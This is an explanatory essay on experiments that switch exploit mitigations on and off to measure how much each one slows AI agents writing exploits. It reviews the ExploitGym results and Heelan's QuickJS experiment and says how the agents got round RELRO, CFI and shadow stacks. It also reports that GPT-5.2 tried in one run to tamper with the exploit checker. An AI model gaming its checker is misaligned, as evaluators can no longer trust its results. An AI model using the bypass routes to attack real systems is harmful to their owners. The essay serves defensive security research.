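# Measuring how much each exploit mitigation slows an AI attacker: experiments that switch protections on and off

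## The five protections and the question the experiment asks

Exploit mitigations are features of compilers, linkers, operating systems and processors that make it harder for an attacker to turn a programming error into control of a computer. They don't remove the error, so the program may still crash when an attacker triggers it. Linux, Windows and other major systems ship several of these protections and normally run them together.

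Until recently, only human attackers did that work. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and try again, now write working exploits too, and there is little published evidence on how much each protection hinders them. To measure this, researchers could build one program with a single known bug many times, switching on different protections each time, then let the same agent attack every build and compare how often it succeeds.

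### From bug to exploit

Programs in C and C++ manage their own memory, so the programmer has to make sure that the code never reads or writes outside the object it is working on and never uses an object after releasing it. Code that does either has a memory-corruption bug. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of attacks and defences on which later work still builds, distinguishes two kinds. In a spatial error, a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) leaves the bounds of its object. The familiar example is the buffer overflow, in which the program copies more data into a space than the space can hold. In a temporal error, the pointer still refers to an object that the program has already released, and using that pointer is called a use-after-free.

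The danger comes from an old design decision, which Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explains to students. Computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, and no hardware tag distinguishes them. Some of the data are addresses that determine what the processor does next. For example, when one function calls another, the processor saves the return address on the stack, the region of memory that also holds the functions' local variables. An overflow in one of those variables can reach the return address.

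Such bugs made up 70% of Microsoft's security defects between 2006 and 2018, and the Chrome team found the same share among its own vulnerabilities, according to the *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Memory-safe languages prevent most of these bugs, but OpenSSF cites a rough estimate that rewriting all C and C++ code would cost $2.4 trillion, so a great deal of old code will still need protections.

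Triggering a bug often only crashes the program, because it touches an invalid address and the operating system stops it. An exploit is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes the program do something the attacker has chosen. An attacker gets from a crash to an exploit through primitives, which are reusable abilities gained from the bug, such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents inputs that trigger 898 known vulnerabilities and asked them to turn each one into an exploit that runs code without permission. One of those inputs, for a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, produced only a harmless error message in the release version of the engine. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, still turned it into an exploit that ran code, on a target with several protections switched off.

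Most exploits are meant to hijack a program's control flow by making the processor jump somewhere the programmer never intended. Szekeres and colleagues divide such an attack into six steps, and each of the five protections acts on one of them.

| What the attacker has to do | Protection in the way |
|---|---|
| Make a pointer invalid | None of the five |
| Read or write through that pointer | None of the five |
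| Change a code pointer (a stored address of code) | RELRO, for one table of addresses |
| Know which address to put there | ASLR with PIE |
| Get the processor to use the changed pointer | Stack canaries and shadow stacks for returns, CFI for calls |
| Get the code at that address to run | NX, if the attacker supplied the code |

Only full memory safety would prevent the error itself. Of the schemes for existing C programs that Szekeres and colleagues reviewed, the most complete increased running time by 116% on average. They also observed that protections are rarely widely used if they slow programs by more than about 10%. The five below slow programs little enough to be practical for ordinary software.

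### What each protection denies the attacker

Non-executable memory (NX, or Data Execution Prevention on Windows) lets a processor mark a region of memory as data only, so that no instructions run from it. The linker, which assembles the finished program, records that the stack does not need to be executable, and the operating system sets the mark when it loads the program. Before NX, attackers could send machine instructions as input and make the processor jump to them. With NX on, those bytes still arrive in memory but will not run, so attackers have to use code that is already there, which is often enough. They can reuse whole library functions or chain short fragments of existing code (return-oriented programming), and the standard C library usually contains enough fragments for any computation. NX also has a gap in programs such as browsers, whose just-in-time compilers write new code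 while the program runs, so that code is briefly in writable memory.

To reuse code, an attacker has to know where it is in memory. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) hides this by having the operating system place the stack, the libraries, the program and the heap (the region for objects that outlive a single function) at random addresses each time the program starts. For this to work fully, the compiler has to produce a position-independent executable (PIE), which runs correctly at any address. Otherwise the main program stays at a fixed address while everything else moves. Szekeres and colleagues described this partial randomisation as normal on Linux in 2013, because PIE slowed 32-bit programs by about 10%. On 64-bit machines the slowdown is now negligible, according to OpenSSF.

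ASLR relies on keeping addresses secret. If an attacker can also read memory, through the same bug or another one, a single disclosed address may be enough to locate useful code. On 32-bit machines, there are few enough possible positions that an attacker can guess the right one. ASLR also doesn't stop attacks that need no address, such as an overflow into an adjacent variable.

A stack canary protects one target, the saved return address. The compiler adds code at the start of a function to place a secret random value, the canary, between the local buffers and the return address. Before the function returns, more added code checks the canary and stops the program if it has changed. The developers of the GCC compiler call such added code instrumentation. An overflow that writes continuously from a buffer to the return address also overwrites the canary, and an attacker who does not know its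 value cannot restore it.

The protection is narrow, and Szekeres and colleagues rank it among the weakest in use. A bug that lets the attacker write directly to a chosen address bypasses the canary. A heap bug normally doesn't overwrite it, and a leak can reveal its secret value. Compilers also add the check only to functions that meet certain conditions, unless the developer requests it for every function.

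RELRO, short for read-only relocations, concerns a different set of stored addresses. A program finds shared library functions through the Global Offset Table, where the loader stores their addresses. To save time at start-up, the loader can wait to fill in an entry until the program first calls that function. The table then has to stay writable, so an attacker with a write primitive can redirect an ordinary library call. Partial RELRO makes some of the loader's data read-only after start-up but leaves the part of the table used for function calls writable. Full RELRO makes the loader fill in every entry at start-up and then make the whole table read-only, which slows the launch of programs with many library functions. OpenSSF considers only full RELRO an effective defence against overwriting the table. Even full RELRO removes only one convenient target, because return addresses and most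 of the program's own function pointers have to stay writable.

Control-flow integrity (CFI) acts later, when the program is about to use a code pointer that the attacker may already have changed. Clang's *Control Flow Integrity* describes the version in Clang, the other main free compiler. The compiler adds a check before indirect calls, whose destinations the program looks up while running. The destination must be a function of the type the call expects. For a virtual call in C++, the object must belong to the expected class or one derived from it. If the check fails, the program aborts. The attacker can still corrupt the pointer but can only point it at functions that would pass the check. The number of such functions depends on the program, and a large one may have many of the same type. Clang's scheme works only for code built with it, and some programs have to give up shared libraries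 to use it.

These checks cover calls, while a shadow stack protects returns by keeping a second copy of every return address in a separate place. When a function returns, the processor or some added code compares the two copies. Returns have their own mechanism because only one return address is correct at any given moment, and a check against a fixed list would have to accept every place in the program that calls the function. Unlike a canary, a shadow stack contains no secret that could leak. Recent Intel processors provide one in hardware, and Linux has supported it since kernel 6.6, though it must still be enabled at run time.

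*Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) compared canaries with shadow stacks on a sample of buffer overflows and found that shadow stacks alone caught significantly fewer. A shadow stack does not detect an overflow that damages the canary but stops short of the return address. The results also varied with the compiler and optimisation level, because both change the stack layout. An experimenter therefore cannot treat the two protections as one toggle (a protection that can be switched on or off while the rest stay fixed).

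What Szekeres and colleagues call a data-only attack gets past nearly all of these protections. For example, an overflow might overwrite a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. The attacker then gains privileges without changing a code pointer or running any injected code. ASLR can hinder the attack if the attacker has to know where the variable is, but the other four protections don't check anything the attacker has changed.

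### One program, one bug, many configurations

Since the protections act on different steps, the value of one can depend on which others are on. The original design for CFI assumes NX, because an attacker who could run his own data as code could forge destinations that pass the check. ASLR and canaries both rely on secrets in memory, so one good read primitive may defeat both. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, call a defence fragile if it fails once an assumption about its setting, its attacker or its neighbouring defences stops holding. They cite research showing that rewriting parts of a CFI-protected C or C++ program in Rust, a memory-safe language, can open a way around the protection, because the remaining unsafe code can overwrite code pointers on the Rust side.

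Jacobs and colleagues propose looking for such gaps with a graph. Its nodes are abilities an attacker may have, its links are the actions that lead from one ability to the next, and each defence covers certain links. If a route to the attacker's goal remains open, the defence has a gap. The graph is useful for design, but it shows only whether a gap exists. Szekeres and colleagues already answered that question for the protections in everyday use in 2013, when they wrote that real exploits could defeat every one of them. Experiments are needed to measure how often a given attacker gets through and how much effort that takes.

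The proposed experiment varies only the protections. The experimenter picks one program with one known bug and builds it in many configurations, mostly by changing compiler and linker options. Five protections that can each be on or off give 32 configurations. The same agent then attacks each configuration in several independent runs, with the same instructions and the same budget. If two configurations differ in a single protection and the agent does worse on one by more than chance would explain, that protection is the likely cause.

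A single score cannot support that conclusion. A score on the bare configuration shows whether the agent can exploit the bug at all, and a score on the full configuration shows whether the whole set of protections stops it. Even both scores together are not enough, as *ExploitGym* illustrates. Its userspace targets, which are ordinary programs outside the operating system's core, have separate switches for canaries and for ASLR with PIE, but Wang and colleagues report results only with the protections all off or all on. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, exploited 107 of these targets without the protections and 25 of the same 107 with them. At least four explanations fit a drop of this kind, and the next table illustrates them with invented success rates.

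| Explanation | Both off | Canary only | ASLR and PIE only | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASLR and PIE do all the work | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| The canary does all the work | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Either one is enough | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the pair has an effect | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

An off-or-on comparison provides only the outer columns, which are identical in every row, yet the advice to a developer would differ a good deal from row to row. If either protection is enough, the developer could drop one without weakening the defence against this agent, but if only the pair works, dropping one would remove all of the benefit. Both cases are interactions, in which the effect of one protection depends on whether another is on.

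GPT-5.4's exploit for V8 raises the same difficulty. It stopped working once ASLR and the browser's sandboxes were turned back on. Wang and colleagues say it failed because ASLR hid the addresses it needed and the sandboxes blocked its later steps. This explanation is plausible, but because the defences were turned back on together, the test does not show whether one of them alone would have stopped the exploit.

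Success against a protected target can also mislead. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits for real software, with bug identifiers from 2011 and 2012, that bypassed both NX and ASLR. All six took control at an indirect call, which stack canaries don't protect, so counting them as wins against a fully protected program would wrongly suggest that canaries are worthless.

### Useless, or still a barrier?

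Experts disagree about what such an experiment would find. Mathias Payer, who co-wrote the 2013 survey and knows the protections well, argues in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (April 2026) that agents "render tedious mitigations useless".

Payer argues that agents are better at exploitation because they get feedback from running the program. In 2025, he writes, people mostly used language models to read source code and report possible bugs, and most of the reports were worthless because nothing had checked them. An agent can test whether the suspicious code is reachable and whether the bug triggers, and once it has a crash it can keep improving the exploit until it gets past the mitigations. The models have also learned from the many contest write-ups, papers and talks that explain how people did this work by hand. On this view, a protection that mainly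 demanded hours of patient, skilled labour loses its value when that labour becomes cheap, and Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity. The reasoning is persuasive for protections that add work without blocking any route of attack, but he does not list which mitigations he counts as tedious, and he offers no measurements.

Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama (2026), in *Poster: Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, conclude the opposite, that ASLR and PIE "remain effective barriers". In their tests on problems from hacking contests, agents nearly always found the bug but often got stuck where they had to learn the randomised addresses. They suggest that any protection that forces an attacker to take additional steps hurts current agents disproportionately. Payer's argument implies otherwise, because an agent with feedback should be able to get through additional steps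 by repeated attempts.

The evidence for ASLR is limited because Fujiwara and colleagues recorded where the agents stopped but did not switch the protections off. An agent that never obtains an address on a hard problem might have failed at the next step even with one. We could attribute the failure to ASLR only if the same agent solved the same problem without it.

An experiment could therefore decide between the two positions by comparing configurations that differ only in ASLR and PIE. It needs enough runs on each configuration, and it has to record both the share of runs that succeed and the effort each success took (in time, tokens or money). If Payer is right, turning the protection on should hardly change the success rate and should add little effort. If Fujiwara and colleagues are right, the success rate should fall sharply, and most failed runs should stop at the point where the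 attacker needs the missing address.

ASLR could well appear to block an agent that has one hour but only delay one that has ten, so the comparison should cover several budgets. It should also cover the other protections, because Payer's claim concerns a whole category, and CFI, which removes destinations an attacker could jump to, may hold up better than a protection that only hides a secret. Both positions describe the agents of early 2026, so the experimenter should keep the builds and run later models on them too.

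## Defining the marginal difficulty of one protection

The simplest way to compare configurations is to count their protections. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) proposes such a score, which gives a process one point each for ASLR, NX, CFI, signed code and running as a 64-bit program. The score is easy to compute, but it assumes that all five features are equally valuable and that none affects the value of another. The second assumption conflicts with the paper's own remark that a 64-bit process makes ASLR more effective.

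An experiment that switches protections on and off can replace the points with measured success rates. Here p(S) is the agent's success rate when the protections in the set S are on and the other studied protections are off. Five protections give 32 such rates, one for each combination. The marginal difficulty of one protection is the drop in p when the experimenter switches it on. That drop can depend on which other protections are on, so a figure for "the effect of ASLR" is hard to interpret unless the experimenter lists them.

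### Four definitions

Suppose an agent attacks one program in four configurations, with these invented success rates:

| Protections on | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| NX | 0.8 |
| ASLR | 0.7 |
| NX and ASLR | 0.2 |

ASLR lowers the agent's success rate by 0.2 when it is the only protection and by 0.6 when NX is already on. The next table gives four ways to turn success rates into one figure per protection. In it, i is the protection being measured, S is any set of the others, and S + i is S with i also switched on.

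| Quantity | Definition | ASLR | NX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of adding it to the bare configuration | p(none) − p(i alone) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attacker's gain from removing it from the full configuration | p(all but i) − p(all) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Main effect | Average of p(S) − p(S + i) over every setting S of the others | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | Average drop when i's turn comes, over every order of switching the protections on | 0.4 | 0.3 |

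The main effect comes from the statistics of experimental design, and the Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 to divide a joint gain among cooperating players. Here the players are the protections and the gain is the success the attacker loses. Two protections can be added in only two orders. Adding ASLR first lowers the attacker's success by 0.2, and adding it second lowers it by 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The value for NX is 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. The two values sum to 0.7, the whole loss between the bare and full configurations. Shapley values always sum to the whole loss, because the successive drops add up to it in every order.

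The main effect and the Shapley value agree for two protections but can differ for three or more, because they weight the settings of the other protections differently. With n protections, the main effect weights all 2ⁿ⁻¹ settings of the others equally, while the Shapley value weights a setting with s of the others on by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. With five protections, the setting with all the others off and the setting with all the others on each count for 1/16 of the main effect but 1/5 of the Shapley value. As a result, main effects need not sum to the whole loss. If the success rate is 0.8 unless all three of a program's protections are on, and 0.2 when they are, each protection has a main effect of 0.15 and a Shapley value of 0.2, so the main effects sum to 0.45 and the Shapley values sum to the whole loss of 0.6.

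An average can also hide whether a developer needs one protection or both. In the earlier invented example, turning on both a canary and ASLR cuts the attacker's success rate from 80% to 20%. Each protection has a Shapley value of 0.3 whether either one alone would cause the full drop or neither has any effect without the other.

The experimenter should therefore also report the interaction, which is a protection's marginal difficulty with the other one on minus its marginal difficulty with the other one off. In the NX and ASLR example, it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and starting from NX gives the same answer, 0.5 − 0.1. A positive interaction means the protections reinforce each other, and a negative one means they overlap. For the canary and ASLR, it is −0.6 if either alone is enough and +0.6 if both are needed. Five toggles form ten pairs, and only some designs let the experimenter estimate all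 ten interactions.

### Why protections interact

Some protections close gaps that others leave. NX and ASLR are the standard example. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes how NX pushed attackers towards reusing existing code, whose addresses ASLR then hid. If only NX is on, an attacker can still reuse code at known addresses. Hiding those addresses matters less if only ASLR is on, because the attacker can still inject code. The two together should therefore add more difficulty than the sum of what each adds alone.

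RELRO and CFI could reinforce each other in a similar way. Full RELRO makes the Global Offset Table read-only but leaves other function pointers writable. If CFI restricts where those pointers can lead, losing the table as a target should hinder the attacker more than it would without CFI.

Other protections overlap because the same ability defeats them all. For example, a read primitive can defeat both ASLR and canaries. ASLR is vulnerable to leaked addresses because it randomises only the base address of each segment (a block of memory such as the program's code), according to *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017), so everything in a segment stays at the same distance from the base. Once an agent has obtained a leak to get past one of the two protections, the other may add very little difficulty.

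A route that avoids all the protections can make every marginal difficulty small. The CFI survey describes two data-only attacks that can carry out any computation and get around CFI, although researchers used to assume that such attacks could only leak information. If the chosen bug offers an easy route of this kind, a capable agent may do almost as well on the full configuration as on the bare one. The experiment would then provide little evidence of how the protections perform when an attacker has to confront them.

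### An interaction can depend on the scale

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs on the bare configuration, and each of two protections independently stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The agent then succeeds in 40% of runs with either protection alone and 20% with both. Each protection halves the success rate whether or not the other is on, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. If the effect is measured as a difference, the first protection added lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points and the second by only 20, which looks like overlap.

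Statisticians often use a third scale, log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a model that adds and subtracts effects on it cannot predict a success rate below 0 or above 1. The NX and ASLR example gives these results on the three scales:

| Scale | ASLR alone | ASLR with NX on | NX alone | NX with ASLR on |
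|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in success rate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.35 | 2.77 | 0.81 | 2.23 |

In log-odds, the Shapley values are 2.06 for ASLR and 1.52 for NX, which sum to the whole drop of 3.58. NX and ASLR reinforce each other on every scale here. When NX is on, ASLR lowers the success rate by three times as much as when NX is off, but lowers the log-odds by only about twice as much.

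When an agent is very capable, two protections can interact when measured by success rate even if their effects on log-odds are separate and equal. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time on the bare configuration, 91% with either protection and 50% with both. Adding the first protection lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points and adding the second lowers it by 41, but each lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. The first drop in success rate is smaller because the agent started near 100%, where the same change in log-odds has less effect on the success rate.

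Differences are the natural choice for estimating how many of 1,000 attacks a protection would stop. Ratios suit obstacles that an attacker has to pass one after another, and log-odds suit statistical models that cover many configurations. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results, since the choice can determine whether they show an interaction. Changing the scale does not solve the problem of an observed rate of exactly 0% or 100%, for which the log-odds are infinite.

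### Choosing the figure for the decision

A defender deciding what to enable next should start from the protections already in place. On a system with NX, the relevant marginal difficulty of ASLR in the example is 0.6, not the 0.2 from the bare configuration or the average of 0.4. A vendor considering removing a slow protection from a fully hardened product needs to know how much the attacker would gain from its removal. If a defender can enable only two protections out of five, it is safest to compare the success rates of all ten possible pairs, because the two protections with the best individual figures may overlap.

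An evaluator may instead have a score from an unprotected target and want to know what it implies for a protected one. This requires the measured drop between the bare configuration and the one in use. Figures for individual protections can't reliably replace that measurement. In the example, subtracting the drop each protection causes on the bare configuration gives a success rate of 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 on the full configuration, three times the true rate. Subtracting the two gains from removal gives −0.2, which is impossible. Subtracting the Shapley values gives the right answer for the full configuration, but only because they sum to a loss that the experimenter has already measured. For a target with ASLR alone, the same method gives 0.5, but the true rate is 0.7.

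Main effects and Shapley values are better suited to summaries, such as a ranking of protections or each protection's share of the total loss. Both average over configurations that hardly any vendor would ship, such as CFI without NX. An experimenter can restrict the average to realistic configurations, but then has to list them, because a different selection may change the ranking.

### Success rate and effort

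A success rate under a fixed budget misses some of the work a protection causes. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs with or without a protection but needs three times as many tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge) when the protection is on, the success rate shows no effect. Experimenters can instead fix the success rate and measure how much time, how many tokens or how much money the agent needs to reach it. They might then find that ASLR triples the number of tokens needed to reach 50% success.

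To find this figure, the experimenter records how much effort each successful run took, plots the share of all runs that had succeeded by each level of effort, and reads off where the curve for each configuration reaches 50%. This still works when the agent eventually succeeds almost always. If a curve never reaches 50%, the experimenter knows only that the figure exceeds the largest budget tested. Averaging effort over only the successful runs would be misleading, because a protection that stopped all but the quickest runs would appear to make the agent faster.

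Measuring effort also helps because a low success rate may offer little protection when the attacker can try again. Suppose that each run in the NX and ASLR example costs $10 and that runs succeed or fail independently. The expected cost of a first success is $10 divided by the success rate, or about $11 on the bare configuration, $12.50 with NX, $14 with ASLR and $50 with both. Four runs in five fail with both protections on, but many attackers could easily afford $50.

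That calculation is too generous to the attacker if failures have a common cause, such as a step that the model cannot work out in any run. Repeated attempts on a real system also risk discovery. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2014), in *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language*, point out that failed attempts against ASLR will most likely crash the attacked program, which makes them easier to detect. A laboratory experiment that lets an agent crash the target without limit measures the attacker's spending but not this risk of detection.

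### What experts estimated for human attackers

Researchers tried to estimate how much protections hinder attackers long before AI agents could write exploits. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, found no quantitative data on how difficult such attacks were or how well security measures worked against them, so they asked experts. The experts estimated the chance that an attacker could run code on a targeted machine in 24 scenarios, 16 involving servers and 8 involving client programs. The researchers combined the answers using Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. The expected success rate ranged from 15% to 67% for servers and from 43% to 67% for clients.

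Holm and colleagues draw on this study and a companion to give figures for individual protections in their manual for a tool that estimates the security of company networks. They give a success rate per workday for each of the eight on/off combinations of ASLR, NX and intrusion prevention (a system that blocks suspicious network traffic). They assume the attacker is a professional penetration tester, someone companies hire to attack their systems, with publicly available tools. At a rate r, the chance of success within t days is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ, and the average time to success is 1/r days. The table gives the rates without intrusion prevention and the results they imply.

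| Protections on | Rate per workday | Average days to success | Success within 1 day | Within 5 days | Within 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.379 | 2.6 | 32% | 85% | over 99% |
| ASLR | 0.155 | 6.5 | 14% | 54% | 95% |
| NX | 0.108 | 9.3 | 10% | 42% | 88% |
| NX and ASLR | 0.103 | 9.7 | 10% | 40% | 87% |

ASLR lowers the estimated success rate of an attacker with five days by 31 percentage points when it is the only protection, but by less than 2 points when NX is on. By these estimates the two protections overlap almost completely, although on technical grounds they should reinforce each other. The experts may have had reasons for this, but other rates in the manual are hard to believe. With NX off, adding ASLR to intrusion prevention raises the attacker's success rate from 0.266 to 0.288, and adding intrusion prevention to ASLR nearly doubles it, from 0.155 to 0.288.

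An earlier survey had also produced a surprising result for NX. For *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2011), Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked fifteen participants in a cyber defence exercise to estimate how likely an attack was to succeed. The questions covered all eight combinations of three variables: whether NX was on, how severe the vulnerability was, and whether the attacker already had user access to the service. Access raised the estimates sharply, but NX made no significant difference (p = 0.32, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time). For a severe vulnerability with user access, the average estimate was slightly higher with NX (86%) than without it (81%).

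The researchers attribute this result to the lack of ASLR and canaries on the exercise network, which let an attacker get around NX by reusing existing code. If they are right, the survey measured NX in the setting where it provides the least protection. But they held the other protections fixed, so this explanation can't be tested with their data.

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2012), also compared the experts' estimates with the attacks that took place in the exercise. The estimates were fairly inaccurate, although giving more weight to the more expert respondents probably made them more accurate. The surveys are therefore more useful as early examples of studying protections in combination than as a source of numbers for today's attackers.

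### One model, one budget and one bug

*The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (2015) formally defines when a defence works, given a particular class of programs, a machine, an attacker and a set of malicious programs that the attacker wants to run. The defence provides resistance if the attacker's chance of success stays below a negligible bound for every program in the class and every malicious program in the set. Changing any of these terms can change whether the defence meets the definition. For example, ordinary ASLR protects many programs against one attack that relies on repeated tries, but only if the attacker gets few attempts.

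An experiment on one program cannot establish a claim about every program in a class, but its results depend on the same kinds of conditions. With the experts' rates, changing the time budget alone can greatly change the measured effect of a protection. Adding ASLR to a bare machine lowers the attacker's chance of success by 17 percentage points with a one-day budget, 31 points with five days and only 4 points with twenty, although it makes the average time to success about 2.4 times as long in all three cases. An experimenter who tested only the longest budget might conclude that ASLR had almost no effect.

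The difficulty a protection adds also depends on the attacker's skill. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, made 1,223 attempts with ready-made exploits, which they chose from the results of automated scans and did not adapt to the target. Only eight succeeded, all with the same exploit. An attacker this weak succeeds so rarely that a protection can hardly lower its success rate. A protection also barely lowers the success rate of an agent that can get past it nearly every time. Testing with a newer model may therefore raise or lower the measured difficulty, depending on how skilled the old model was.

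The difficulty a protection adds also depends on the bug. A canary that stops most attacks on a stack overflow may do nothing against a use-after-free on the heap, and an average over the two doesn't describe either accurately. The average also changes with the mix of bugs, so an experimenter who reports one should include the figure for each bug class, along with the model and the budget.

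## The QuickJS experiment: protections added in steps to one program

The published experiment closest to this design is Sean Heelan's, from January 2026. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how he took one program with one bug, added protections in steps, and had AI agents write exploits at each step. He concludes that we should prepare for a time when a group's ability to develop exploits depends on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. His results are good evidence of what the agents could do, but much weaker evidence of how much each protection slowed the agents down.

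### One unknown bug and two models

The program was QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter of about 74,000 lines of C. The bug is a use-after-free in which QuickJS looks up an address inside a buffer, lets the script resize the buffer, and then writes to the old address. It is especially useful to attackers because they control both the value written and where in the freed memory it goes. An agent that Heelan had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found the bug. No public exploit for it existed, so the models could not recall one from their training data.

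*Anamnesis*, the technical write-up Heelan released with his code, describes the two agents he built, one on Opus 4.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each received a report of the bug, an input that triggers it and a Linux system with ordinary debugging tools, but no advice on developing exploits or getting past particular protections. Heelan normally ran each model ten times per setting, with a budget of 30 million tokens per run, which costs about $30 with Opus 4.5. An automatic checker tested whether each exploit worked. In the first four settings, the exploit had to start a shell (a program that runs commands), and the checker waited for a network connection that QuickJS cannot make by itself.

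### The five steps

Heelan kept ASLR (with PIE) and NX on in every setting. His list of protections does not include stack canaries, though they would probably have mattered little for a heap bug. The last step added a sandbox that used a Linux kernel filter to stop QuickJS from starting other programs.

| Setting | Task | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Effort reported for this setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
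| Partial RELRO | Start a shell | Solved | Solved | Fastest success (GPT-5.2): about 30 minutes, 6 million tokens |
| Full RELRO | Start a shell | Solved | Solved | None |
| Full RELRO and CFI | Start a shell | Solved | Solved | None |
| Full RELRO, CFI and shadow stack | Start a shell | Solved | Solved | None |
| Full RELRO, CFI, shadow stack and sandbox | Write a file | Not run | Solved in one of four runs | Just over 3 hours, 50 million tokens, about $50 |

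"Solved" means that at least one run succeeded. In his summary, Heelan doesn't report how many of the ten runs did, and his only information about effort is that the agents solved most tasks in less than an hour. He also released the full record of the experiments, including the agents' work logs, so other researchers could try to count the successful runs and the tokens each one used.

Two more settings fall outside this sequence. Both had full RELRO and a sandbox, and the exploit had to contact another machine, receive a file from it and save it. Both models managed this in the first setting. In the second, Heelan also required the exploit to work out every address it needed while running, without relying on fixed distances specific to one build. GPT-5.2 succeeded again (in one run it also tried to tamper with the checker), but Opus 4.5 failed in all ten runs.

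Heelan writes on his blog that Opus 4.5 solved all but two of the scenarios. The exceptions are this failure and the last row of the table, which Opus 4.5 never attempted because Heelan had seen it struggle on similar tasks and wanted to concentrate his resources on GPT-5.2.

### How the agents got past each addition

In every setting, the agents first turned the bug into a general ability to read and change the running program's memory. They could then look up the addresses that ASLR hid. Each new protection mainly determined which stored pointer was still worth changing.

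With partial RELRO, the Global Offset Table was writable, and overwriting it was the most direct route. Full RELRO made the table read-only, so the agents moved to function pointers that have to stay writable, in the interpreter's own objects and in the C library. CFI then restricted where the interpreter's own calls could lead. Opus 4.5 consistently changed return addresses instead, which Clang's CFI does not check. GPT-5.2 did the same in some runs and in others used pointers in the C library, which had no CFI because Heelan had applied it only to QuickJS.

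The shadow stack protected the return addresses, so both models went back to function pointers. They either used the unprotected ones in the C library or redirected a call in QuickJS to another function of the type CFI expected. In the last setting, the sandbox still allowed access to files. GPT-5.2 gained that access through the C library, without changing a return address or starting another program.

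As Heelan stresses, the agents used known gaps in the protections, the same ones that human exploit developers use. The complete chains of steps were new, but none of the exploits broke a protection in a new and general way. Experimenters should therefore describe each toggle precisely. Here, "CFI on" means CFI on the interpreter alone. Enabling it on the C library as well would have closed at least one of the routes that both models took.

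An anonymous commenter on Hacker News objected that the agents had started from the most powerful kind of vulnerability, and that most mitigations are not meant to stop an attacker who can already read and write any memory. The commenter added that these protections stop many weaker bugs from being exploited. If that is right, the experiment tested the protections where they were least likely to work, and a bug that allowed only a limited write might have produced much larger differences between the settings.

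### What the steps isolate

From partial RELRO up to the shadow stack, each step changes one protection and leaves the task, the models and the budget alone. That is the comparison a toggled experiment needs, and there are three of them for each model. The trouble is the outcome Heelan reports. Both models solved all four settings, and a setting counts as solved after a single success in ten runs, which even a fairly unsuccessful agent will usually achieve:

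| Success rate per run | Chance of at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

CFI could have cut an agent's success rate from 90% to 30% or had no effect at all, and the setting would almost certainly have appeared as solved either way. heise online's *AI and Security*, an otherwise careful press account, reports that the added protections made the task progressively and sometimes drastically harder. That may well be true, but the fact that the settings were solved is not evidence for it.

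The token counts don't show how much each protection slowed the attacker either. The 6 million tokens in the first setting were for the fastest success in the whole experiment, while the 50 million in the last were for the only success on a different task, so the eightfold difference doesn't measure the effect of the protections. Heelan says that as the tasks got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more tokens, until his budget became the limit. This suggests that the protections, or his other changes, added effort. Token counts for every run in the first four settings would show how much of that effort each protection caused.

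#### Protections that were always on

Every setting in the experiment has both ASLR and NX, so the results cannot show how much difficulty either one adds. The same is true of a smaller protection in the C library, which scrambles some of the library's stored pointers with a secret value.

Still, every successful exploit got past ASLR, which bears on the dispute between Payer and Fujiwara et al. over whether ASLR still hinders agents. Hidden addresses were not a reliable barrier for these two models once a bug let them read memory. Measuring how many tokens the models spent finding the addresses, and how many failed runs ended at that step, would require a matching set of runs with ASLR off.

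#### One order out of six

The experiment covers four of the eight possible combinations of full RELRO, CFI and the shadow stack, adding them in one of six possible orders. Even with exact success rates, it would show CFI's effect on the attacker only with full RELRO on and the shadow stack off, which is not enough to calculate a Shapley value.

The agents' routes suggest that the order in which protections were added affected how much each one slowed them. When CFI was added, return addresses were still unprotected, and both models could switch to attacking those. If the shadow stack had already been on, they would have lacked that alternative, and CFI would probably have slowed them more. The shadow stack was added when Opus 4.5 depended on return addresses. If it had been added before CFI, it might have slowed the agents very little, since they already had exploits that changed function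 pointers instead. The two protections probably reinforce each other, but the experiment tested only one order, so it cannot confirm this.

Running the four missing combinations ten times each with Opus 4.5 would complete the set and cost at most about $1,200, at $30 per run.
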